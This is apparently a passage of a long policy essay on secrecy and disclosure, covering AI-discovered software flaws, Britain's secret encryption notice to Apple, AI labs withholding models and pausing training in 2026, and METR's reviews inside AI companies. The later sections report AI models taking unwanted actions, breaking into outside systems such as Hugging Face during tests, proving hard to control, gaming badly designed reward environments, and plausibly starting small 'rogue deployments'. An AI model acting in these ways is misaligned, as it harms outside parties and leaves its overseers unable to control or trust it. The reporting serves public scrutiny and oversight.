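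AI also weakens the best argument for keeping a flaw, which is that nobody else is likely to find it. In 2017 the research organisation RAND studied a set of flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of them each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25 percent. If AI raised the yearly rate to 25 percent, an illustrative figure, the chance would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 percent. Reconsidering kept flaws once a year would then be too slow. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) asserts that governments were already using some of the flaws Mythos found, but offers no evidence.

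Disclosure has become riskier too. An AI agent found a flaw in remote-access software, and Google saw attackers exploit it within four days of its announcement. Software makers that receive thousands of reports at once cannot fix everything quickly. That is a good reason to report flaws to them privately and in order of urgency, but it does not justify keeping the flaws for spying.

In May 2026, 35 members of the House of Representatives asked the White House to decide which sensitive AI findings to make public, which to share only with trusted defenders and which to keep inside the government, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*. On 2 June President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to find flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and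 Security* (2026), gives the NSA a consulting role but does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, and companies take part voluntarily.

It is therefore unclear whether the NSA may use a flaw that has reached Gold Eagle but that the maker has not yet fixed. The charter seems to apply if the clearinghouse finds the flaw itself, but this is less clear if a company reports it. Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* notes that the government has not explained how it will protect the sensitive information it receives. Companies may stop reporting flaws if they suspect the NSA of using their reports for spying.

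Daniel, who had described the early failures of the process, joined Healey in calling for it to change in *After the Flood* (2026), because AI is about to uncover so many flaws. One useful change would be for the government to promise publicly that Gold Eagle will pass every flaw a company reports only to people who can fix it or protect against it. The government could make that promise without naming any flaws, but companies would need an auditor to tell them whether the government was keeping it.

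## Britain's secret order to Apple and the right to know that it existed

The British government can order a company to maintain a way into the protected data on its service, and the company is not allowed to tell its customers. The home secretary reportedly gave Apple such an order in January 2025, covering users' iCloud backups. Newspapers reported it within weeks, but for almost two years the government would not say whether the order existed.

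### What a notice can require

The order is a technical capability notice. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give one to a communications company, in Britain or abroad, to make sure it can help when the authorities have a warrant. The notice can oblige the company to remove encryption that it applied itself. The police and intelligence agencies still need a warrant to read a target's data.

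The home secretary must first consult the company and then get approval from a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge whom the prime minister appoints to check the use of surveillance powers. The commissioner reviews the home secretary's conclusions that the notice is necessary and its demands proportionate. The check is limited because the commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, under which a judge asks whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether it was the best available. According to the copy of the Act kept by GUARDINT, a commissioner who refuses must give the home secretary written reasons, and the home secretary can then ask the chief commissioner to decide instead. The Act does not require written reasons for an approval.

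The company must not reveal the notice's existence or contents without the home secretary's permission. Parliament debated the power and published the law that grants it, but each use is meant to be a deep secret.

### The leak and the missing feature

Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read their backups even if a court tells it to (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the home secretary had demanded a general ability to view such material, including that of users outside Britain.

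Later that month Apple withdrew the feature from Britain. It did not say why, and The Record pointed out that if the reason was a notice, the law would have forbidden Apple to disclose it. Apple said that it had never built a backdoor into its products and never would. British users could see that they had lost a security feature, but nobody with direct knowledge of the reason could tell them what it was.

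### The fight over the bare details

Apple challenged the home secretary's powers in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the judges to keep even the "bare details" secret, meaning the existence of the claim, its subject and the names of the parties. On 5 March it also asked them not to list the hearing publicly.

In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the judges, Singh and Johnson (2025), called a hearing with no public trace "a truly extraordinary step", though they did not rule one out in exceptionally rare cases. They posted a notice that gave the date, the case number and their own names but did not name the parties. Ten media organisations, a news agency, three campaign groups and five members of the US Congress then wrote to the tribunal. Journalists had already guessed which case it was, but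 the notice let people object to a specific hearing.

The home secretary argued that publishing the bare details would damage national security, and relied on the government's long-standing policy of neither confirming nor denying individual notices. Her evidence was an unpublished statement by the head of the Home Office's investigatory powers unit. Apple replied that courts should sit openly unless there are compelling reasons not to. It disputed the conclusion that publication would do harm, but not the facts in the statement. The tribunal's barrister partly agreed with Apple, and put the case for the press and campaigners, who could not attend.

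The law favoured the home secretary. The tribunal's rules forbid it to disclose information in a way that harms national security. The judges had to accept her view of what would be harmful unless it was irrational or legally flawed, for example because it contained "a serious logical or methodological error".

The judges still rejected it on 7 April. In the public judgment, they said only that they did not accept that revealing the bare details would do damage, and they left their reasons to a fuller judgment. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* reports that only Apple and the Home Office received the fuller judgment. Other readers could therefore tell that the judges had found a fault serious enough to overcome their usual deference, but not what the fault was. The judges also warned against taking the ruling as a sign that the press reports were true.

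### Arguing about an imaginary notice

In July 2025 the tribunal let the Home Office keep its policy of not admitting to the notice and decided to try the case on "assumed facts", as Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action on encryption* (2025) reported. The two sides would argue in public as if a notice with certain terms existed, and the judges would decide whether such a notice was lawful.

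The assumed notice required Apple to "remove electronic protection where practicable" from cloud backups, and it applied to iCloud users everywhere. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* went too far in treating these terms as confirmation of what the government had demanded, since parties can argue from an assumption without admitting that it is true.

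Assumed facts work well for a pure question of law, such as whether the home secretary's power extends abroad, but are much less useful for deciding whether a notice is proportionate, which depends on what the real notice demands and why the government needs it. Privacy International, which had brought its own claim with the rights group Liberty and two individuals, called it "absurd" to keep up the fiction.

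Meanwhile, the United States was pressing Britain to drop the demand, which President Trump compared to something "you hear about with China". On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to do so. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, reportedly covering only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

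### The tribunal confirms the notice

Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) heard the renewed argument about secrecy in three sessions that September. The first was public, the second excluded the campaigners, and the third excluded both the campaigners and Apple. A barrister for the tribunal argued on behalf of the excluded parties, which is close to the adversarial practice that Bruno recommends.

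The Home Office told the judges that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" any notice. But *The Times* reported in 2025 that Home Office sources had confirmed the order, and the *Financial Times* quoted senior British officials on the dispute. The Home Office said it had investigated and found no government source. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the Home Office gave no details of the investigation. It also produced no assessment showing any harm from the April 2025 disclosures, although it had predicted harm and had 17 months to look for it.

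On 19 November the judges confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the press briefings. An unauthorised leak could also explain the articles, but the Home Office had given the judges little reason to believe there had been one. The government had also let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" already knew about the notice, and observed that people could learn about it from Google's chatbot.

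The notice's contents remain secret for now. The judges agreed that publishing everything would damage national security but said this did not justify hiding every detail, and they will decide later what to release. They have not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc reports that the tribunal can decide two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public: that the power does not cover interception outside Britain, and that the government cannot use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* (2026) lists the other three as inadequate consultation, disproportionate interference with human rights, and treating Apple differently from its competitors. Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable in Britain.

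### The case for neither confirming nor denying

This kind of reply is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the Central Intelligence Agency used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that such records existed.

The reply works only if officials give it every time. Suppose a journalist asks the Home Office about ten companies, one of which has a notice. If officials truthfully deny the other nine, their silence about the tenth reveals the notice, so they have to answer all ten in the same words. Officials can explain this policy openly without weakening it, which supports the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's view that such replies can pass a publicity test, given suitable checks.

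The objection is that a general principle can leave out the part people would object to. The Home Office's stated principle was "we never confirm or deny a notice". Judging by the tribunal's findings, the principle it acted on was closer to one with exceptions for journalists who wouldn't name it and allies it needed to placate. It could hardly have told the judges about those exceptions and still asked them to protect the policy.

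Making an exception for Apple need not expose the other nine companies. If the government had to confirm every correct press report, a newspaper could expose them by naming each company in turn and seeing which reports the government confirmed. The tribunal avoided most of this danger by relying on what officials had done as well as on how widely people knew the story.

American courts are stricter about what counts as public. They generally reject a Glomar response only if the government has officially acknowledged the fact it is refusing to confirm or deny, so a leak is not enough. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, after the president and other officials had discussed the strikes publicly. Anonymous briefings like those in *The Times* would probably not have met that standard. The American rule stops leakers from forcing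 the government to confirm a secret, but it also lets officials brief reporters anonymously and then tell a court that nothing is public. The British approach is better on this point, as long as judges test whether officials authorised the briefing.

Freedom-of-information law can require even less justification for secrecy. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which rules on complaints about refused requests, allowed the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny that it held information about the Apple notice. The decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), relied on an exemption for information about the security services. Officials can use this exemption without showing that an answer would do harm.

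### When existence is worth hiding

Hiding the existence of a notice can serve security even when its contents are already secret. Suspects might quickly leave a small messaging service if they learned that it had received a notice, even without knowing the terms. In that case, keeping the notice's existence secret would protect the investigation more than keeping its details secret.

That argument was very weak in Apple's case by 2026. Anyone in Britain who wanted Advanced Data Protection could see that it was gone, and a criminal who was already 95 percent sure of the reason would hardly behave differently if it were confirmed. The argument may have been weaker than the Home Office claimed even before the leak. Martin recalls that technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that the details of any such scheme would probably come out, and that criminals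 would not simply switch services when they did. Andrew Dwyer, who lectures on information security at Royal Holloway, thinks an order that can remove encryption from millions of people should not get the same protection as a live operation. This seems right, because a live operation has a few targets and an end date, while such an order can change a product for everyone who uses it.

### What secret approval achieved

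The Act required a judicial commissioner to approve the notice before Apple received it. This is a better safeguard than the American board that decides which software flaws to keep secret, because a senior judge gains nothing from the surveillance. The home secretary also had to make a case that a judge would accept. Apple could object during the consultation and go to the tribunal, both without publicity.

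But Apple was the only outsider who could object, and its interests are not the same as its customers'. Gabbard wrote that she had not known about the demand until the press reported it. If the assumed facts match the first notice, a commissioner approved a demand that covered every iCloud user in the world, and the government gave it up within about eight months, after the Americans complained. The commissioner may have applied the law correctly, but a review of whether the home secretary's conclusions were reasonable is not designed to find out how foreign governments or their citizens would react. Because the review is secret, the commissioner cannot ask them.

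The American pressure and the campaigners' claim resulted from the leak, not from official acknowledgement. Acknowledgement led to an argument about the real notice. Earlier in 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, had refused to discuss it in Parliament "for obvious reasons of national security". On the day of the November ruling, a government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies pursue criminals, and that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions. These are serious arguments, and members of Parliament could have answered them in 2025 if ministers had been willing to make them.

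Customers of other companies have gained much less. The tribunal confirmed Apple's notice largely because officials had talked about it. If the Home Office has served a notice on another company and said nothing about it, the ban on disclosure still applies, and that company's users have no reason to ask whether a notice exists.

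## AI models withheld and training slowed in 2026

AI developers withheld models long before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a smaller version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared that people would misuse the full one. It released the full model that November, and GPT-2 could do very little by today's standards, according to *Too dangerous to release*, a news feature on restricted AI. OpenAI announced at the time that it was withholding the full model, and outsiders could try the smaller version and judge whether the fears were plausible. In 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic withheld far more capable models and slowed the training of others, and the public often found out late.

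### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. The company said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. It gave the partners in Project Glasswing access first so they could repair important software. The same day, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), a long account of the model's abilities, tests and risks.

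In late May, Anthropic said its safeguards had improved enough for a wide release within weeks (Insurance Journal, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). The public version, Fable 5, followed in June. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as Mythos 5, but more classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests. The public could therefore use the same model, but only with the added classifiers, while Mythos 5 remained available by invitation only.

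In October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev. Anthropic had therefore been withholding the model for at least five weeks when it announced the decision.

Outsiders could check Anthropic's main claim unusually well because its partners ran the model on real software and saw the flaws it found. They were less able to check its assessment of the other risks. In its risk report, Anthropic called the overall risk of misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models". It removed passages from the report because they might help someone misuse the model or were commercially sensitive, though it planned to show them to some outside reviewers.

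The blog's author thinks equally capable models, such as GLM 5.3, are already freely available. If so, restricting Mythos 5 to invited users protects people less than it did in April, when defenders needed a head start.

### The model that OpenAI pulled back

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its own staff's access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model had taken unwanted actions that the usual tests had not predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring access.

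The public learned of the pause several weeks after it ended. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* puts the delay between one of the incidents and its disclosure at ten weeks or more. OpenAI had good reason to understand the failures and repair what they had exposed before describing them. But it could have announced in one sentence that it had paused a model, without revealing any weakness.

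OpenAI deserves some credit for withdrawing a model that its researchers found very useful and for disclosing that it had done so, since no law required either. But it named no outside reviewer. It tested the new safeguards by replaying some of the earlier tasks, and it decided for itself that the unwanted actions the safeguards still missed were of low severity.

### Publishing the results but not the model

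In May, two months before that disclosure, OpenAI announced that the same model had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. OpenAI did not mention the model's unwanted behaviour.

Proofs suit this kind of release, in which a company shows results to a few experts before everyone else. The experts can catch mistakes and explain the argument. It matters little whether they have a stake in the result, because anyone can check the proof once it is public.

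The case against slow release is that proofs in pure mathematics rarely help attackers, so the security reasons for withholding a model don't apply to the proofs it produces. Mathematicians without early access to the results may spend months on a problem that a company has already solved, while those with access can start working on the consequences. An unreleased OpenAI model has helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. A company that publishes such results a few at a time also controls how capable the public thinks its unreleased models are.

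OpenAI could answer much of this objection by publishing a list of the problems it believes its models have solved, with a date for releasing each proof. This would not show how the model behaves, though, and mathematicians who checked the proofs would learn almost nothing about whether the model is safe to use.

### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on 14 August, in a risk report covering the period to 15 July. The company considered the model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and had no plans to release it. Staff were already using both models "heavily" for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

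Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and never means to release. It did not say that the model was too dangerous to release. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a model that staff use heavily is no longer just an experiment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help rivals advance.

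Mowshowitz also reports scores from a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. It was therefore the most useful of the three for building later models, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep it, and outsiders had reason to ask about it.

Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in ability. METR's reviews of the report came out only after the model had been in use for months.

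### Slowing training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and a scoring rule rewards it for success. Developers call the tasks and their scoring rules "environments". This training makes models much more capable, but a badly designed environment can reward cheating.

OpenAI slowed this training in the summer for two reasons. Its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, as OpenAI disclosed in July. Its next model, Astra, then did so well on hacking tests that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" ability. OpenAI's previously published definition of this level includes, for example, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*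 (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it added that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest run.

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August. It had paused its higher-risk environments "for several weeks" after disclosing that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic also revealed that in April it had frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month, and had found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

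| Decision | When it took effect | When the company announced it | Position by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic froze changes to its environments | April | 31 August | Over for about three months |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models | After the July incident | 18 August | Over |
| OpenAI held back its largest run | OpenAI did not give a date | 18 August | Still on hold |
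| Anthropic paused higher-risk environments | Around August | 31 August | Mostly over |
| OpenAI restarted its largest run | 28 August | 1 September | Under way |

Only one of the four slowdowns was still fully in force when the public learned of it, and it ended ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had put new safety and security requirements in place by then.

Late announcements also misled people comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's pause. But Anthropic had probably already stopped some of its riskier training by then, so readers who concluded that only OpenAI had slowed down were probably wrong. Anthropic's statement was not false, since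 a company can switch off some training environments and keep training the model in others.

Neither company named an outsider who had checked that the training had stopped or agreed that it was safe to restart. OpenAI wrote that it intended to involve external organisations, and Anthropic planned to have METR review its incidents.

### The employees' warning

On 24 November Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* recounts that the sources found these models difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control during tests. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

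OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". To strengthen security, it had also delayed the early training of a recent model, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*.

The worry is probably common inside the companies, given the number of sources, and neither company contradicted it in its answer. But readers cannot examine the tests and do not know how many employees disagree. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. That would help if the employees could bring evidence.

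### Withheld from the public but still in use

Anthropic's point about internal models is correct and applies to Model 2. Withholding a model stops outsiders from misusing it, but most of the other risks remain if the company's own staff keep using it.

| What the company does | Misuse by customers | Harmful actions by the model | Theft of the model | Flaws passed on to later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
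| Releases it | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Withholds it but uses it | Prevented | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Stores it unused | Prevented | Prevented | Possible | Prevented |
| Never trains it | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

An internal model may be riskier in some ways than a public one, because researchers often test versions without the usual safeguards and the model may have access to the company's code and computers. Transformer reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June. A subtle fault in a model that writes this much code could affect later models, and the company might not notice.

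Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the danger to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers. A customer has at least chosen to use a risky model and can stop, but Hugging Face had no such choice about OpenAI's test. People who don't know about a risk cannot take precautions, ask for a safeguard or object, and they may not realise afterwards who harmed them.

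By Bok's standard, Anthropic would have to justify its use of Model 2 to these people too, but it cannot ask everyone whose computers the model might damage. It can still say publicly that its staff are using a model more capable than any on sale, what kinds of harm the model might do to outsiders, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. None of this would help an attacker much. California already requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use to a state office, but not to the public.

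In November Anthropic announced a limit on use as well as release. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The rule exempts work on safety and security. The site techtrenches.dev objects that the company decides which work counts as safety. This matters because a better method for training an honest model may also train a more capable one.

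### Pauses that rivals cannot see

A company that pauses in secret gains time to fix its own model and hides its position from competitors. But a rival that would have slowed down in response will see no reason to, because it doesn't know about the pause.

An announcement solves this problem, but a rival may use the delay to catch up. The rival may also infer that the company has reached an ability worth worrying about, and look for the same ability. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models.

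On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen to delay the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

techtrenches.dev asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that this pause happened. Nobody outside had seen the November date, nobody will see the training start, and the company decides when it is ready. There is one partial check. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing of 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a company that misleads investors can face legal penalties. This makes it likely that something really moved, but it does not confirm either date.

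Anthropic could easily have made the first date checkable by publishing a hash of its training schedule in the summer and revealing the schedule in November. But even a genuine schedule cannot prove that the company's computers were not training the model in December, because that requires someone to look at what the computers are doing.

An AI company that trains a model during a pause can later say it trained the model after the pause ended, whereas the flu researchers of 2012 could hardly have published work done during their pause.

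### Amodei's September proposal

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. The essay proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and the industry set the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises these proposals.

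The order makes sense, because an agreement about pace is of little use unless someone can check that the parties are keeping it. An evaluator inside the company could see the training schedule and what the computers are running, and could confirm a pause without publishing anything useful to a rival. The second and third steps are much harder. Chinese companies have less reason to slow down while they are behind, and the export controls that Amodei wants to keep are meant to keep them behind.

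In his second essay, in November, Amodei called for a law making such measures compulsory, because a single company that ignored a voluntary scheme could endanger everyone. He also wanted every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's own 14, before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI tried a different way of making progress visible. On 22 November its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives figures for how well the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text after pretraining. Developers usually keep such figures secret. Pachocki acknowledged that they would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

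The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. A model processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the actual next token was given probability *p*, its loss is −ln *p*. The log-perplexity, *L*, is the average loss over the whole text. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual tokens is e^−*L*, so a lower score is better.

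Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities Pachocki associates with each score. The probabilities below follow from the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
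| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on this measure and others, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One milestone might be finding a better way to monitor a model than reading the reasoning it writes out. The last row of the table is the best argument for such a limit. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear in that range, but does not know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them, so a limit based only on known dangers would come too late.

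The measure has serious weaknesses. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists four that Pachocki admitted. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any particular task. It misses improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and progress will look slower as models approach it, even if their abilities keep growing quickly.

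The third weakness matters most for a limit, because a company could stay just above the agreed score and still make its model far more capable through reinforcement learning, which both companies slowed in August. Any limit on pretraining would therefore need to be paired with a limit on the training that follows.

Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the test text is a sample of the company's own code. An independent body could solve this by scoring every company's models on a secret collection of text. It would have to measure the loss per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently. But other developers have not published comparable figures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so a limit based on them could currently be applied only to OpenAI.

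Some independent observers were still impressed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for disclosing the record despite the disadvantage to itself, and quoted a METR staff member who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to a limit on computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss.

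### Commercial motives and competition law

The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* complains that restricting access to a product because it is too dangerous to sell is good advertising, since the company can promise customers something that almost nobody else may have. A call for limits can also serve the company that makes it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

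The evidence on motive is mixed. Anthropic probably lost sales and part of its lead by withholding Mythos for about four months. But its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the six-week pretraining delay, eleven days after they began trading. Heath (2026) had guessed in August, in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, that a pause like OpenAI's by a listed company would provoke a strong market reaction. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much. It does not show that they welcomed the delay, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day and funds that follow the index had to buy.

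A model that staff do not train or use is equally harmless whatever the company's motive for pausing. But a selfish motive makes the company's own account less reliable about when the pause began, how much it covered and why it ended. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long these efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally.

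American antitrust law poses a different problem because it generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, and a promise by the leading companies to delay better models could look like one. Customers might pay more for older models, and smaller rivals might suspect that the limits were meant to keep them out. Anthropic presumably had antitrust law in mind when it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together.

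A company can usually pause alone without breaking these rules, and it can publish its reasons. The legal risk grows when companies discuss terms in private, make their promises depend on one another, or exchange figures they would normally hide from competitors. But companies that want to match each other's pauses need to do some of these things. A government could reduce the risk by setting the limit itself, or by approving the terms and publishing them so that customers could see that the companies had agreed to delay dangerous models rather than to raise prices.

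## Outside investigators inside AI companies, 2025–2026

Anthropic and OpenAI slowed parts of their training in 2026, but neither named an outsider who had confirmed it. Confirming it would have required access to internal records, which very few outsiders had. METR, the nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, had more access than most. In October 2025 it was reading documents that Anthropic sent, and a year later six of its staff had Anthropic laptops and office space. But in its most ambitious investigation, METR could not publish most of the evidence that had persuaded it.

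### Asking the company direct questions

In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through unwanted actions of their own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers checked this claim. They read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests, and they interviewed key employees.

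METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions that METR expected the argument to depend on. In follow-up questions, METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of the programs that monitor its models, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Direct questions are useful because a company can leave an awkward fact out of a report without lying, but would have to lie to deny it when asked. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

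Anthropic made small redactions and marked each one in the text, so readers could see where something was missing. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance. The only redactions that mattered to its conclusions concerned how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this material, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

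METR agreed that the risk was low. It raised 6 significant and 17 minor objections in a draft of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the published version. METR explained that Anthropic had dealt with many of the problems. This is a good reason to let a reviewer comment early, but it also makes the final review look milder than the reviewer's first impression of the company's work. METR's disclosure of the earlier counts helps, but a list of the dropped objections would have helped more.

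### Evidence left out from the start

Anthropic's next general risk report, in February 2026, included a section on the danger that AI models would greatly speed up AI research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about its staff's use of a model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

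METR had no redactions to judge this time, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

Redaction statements cover only what a company has cut, so a company can get a clean statement by never putting the sensitive evidence in the document. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this on purpose, but the effect on readers is the same. One remedy is for the reviewer to write down everything its conclusion depends on, so that the company has to cut sensitive material passage by passage. METR did this in its later assessment of Anthropic's research, where the cuts were very large.

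### A pilot that companies could leave silently

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and to unpublished information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. In its report, published that May, METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

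METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided how much of the company's unpublished information METR could use in the public report. Until it approved the use of any, a company could leave the pilot and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. A company could apparently have read METR's private findings, disliked them and left.

All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth joined and withdrew. As the earlier worked example showed, silence is informative only when people know that a review is under way, and they can't know this if companies can leave without being named. METR could have announced the participants at the start, but fewer companies might then have agreed to an untried process. That risk was a reasonable excuse for withholding the names during a pilot, but it would be a poor one once assessments are regular.

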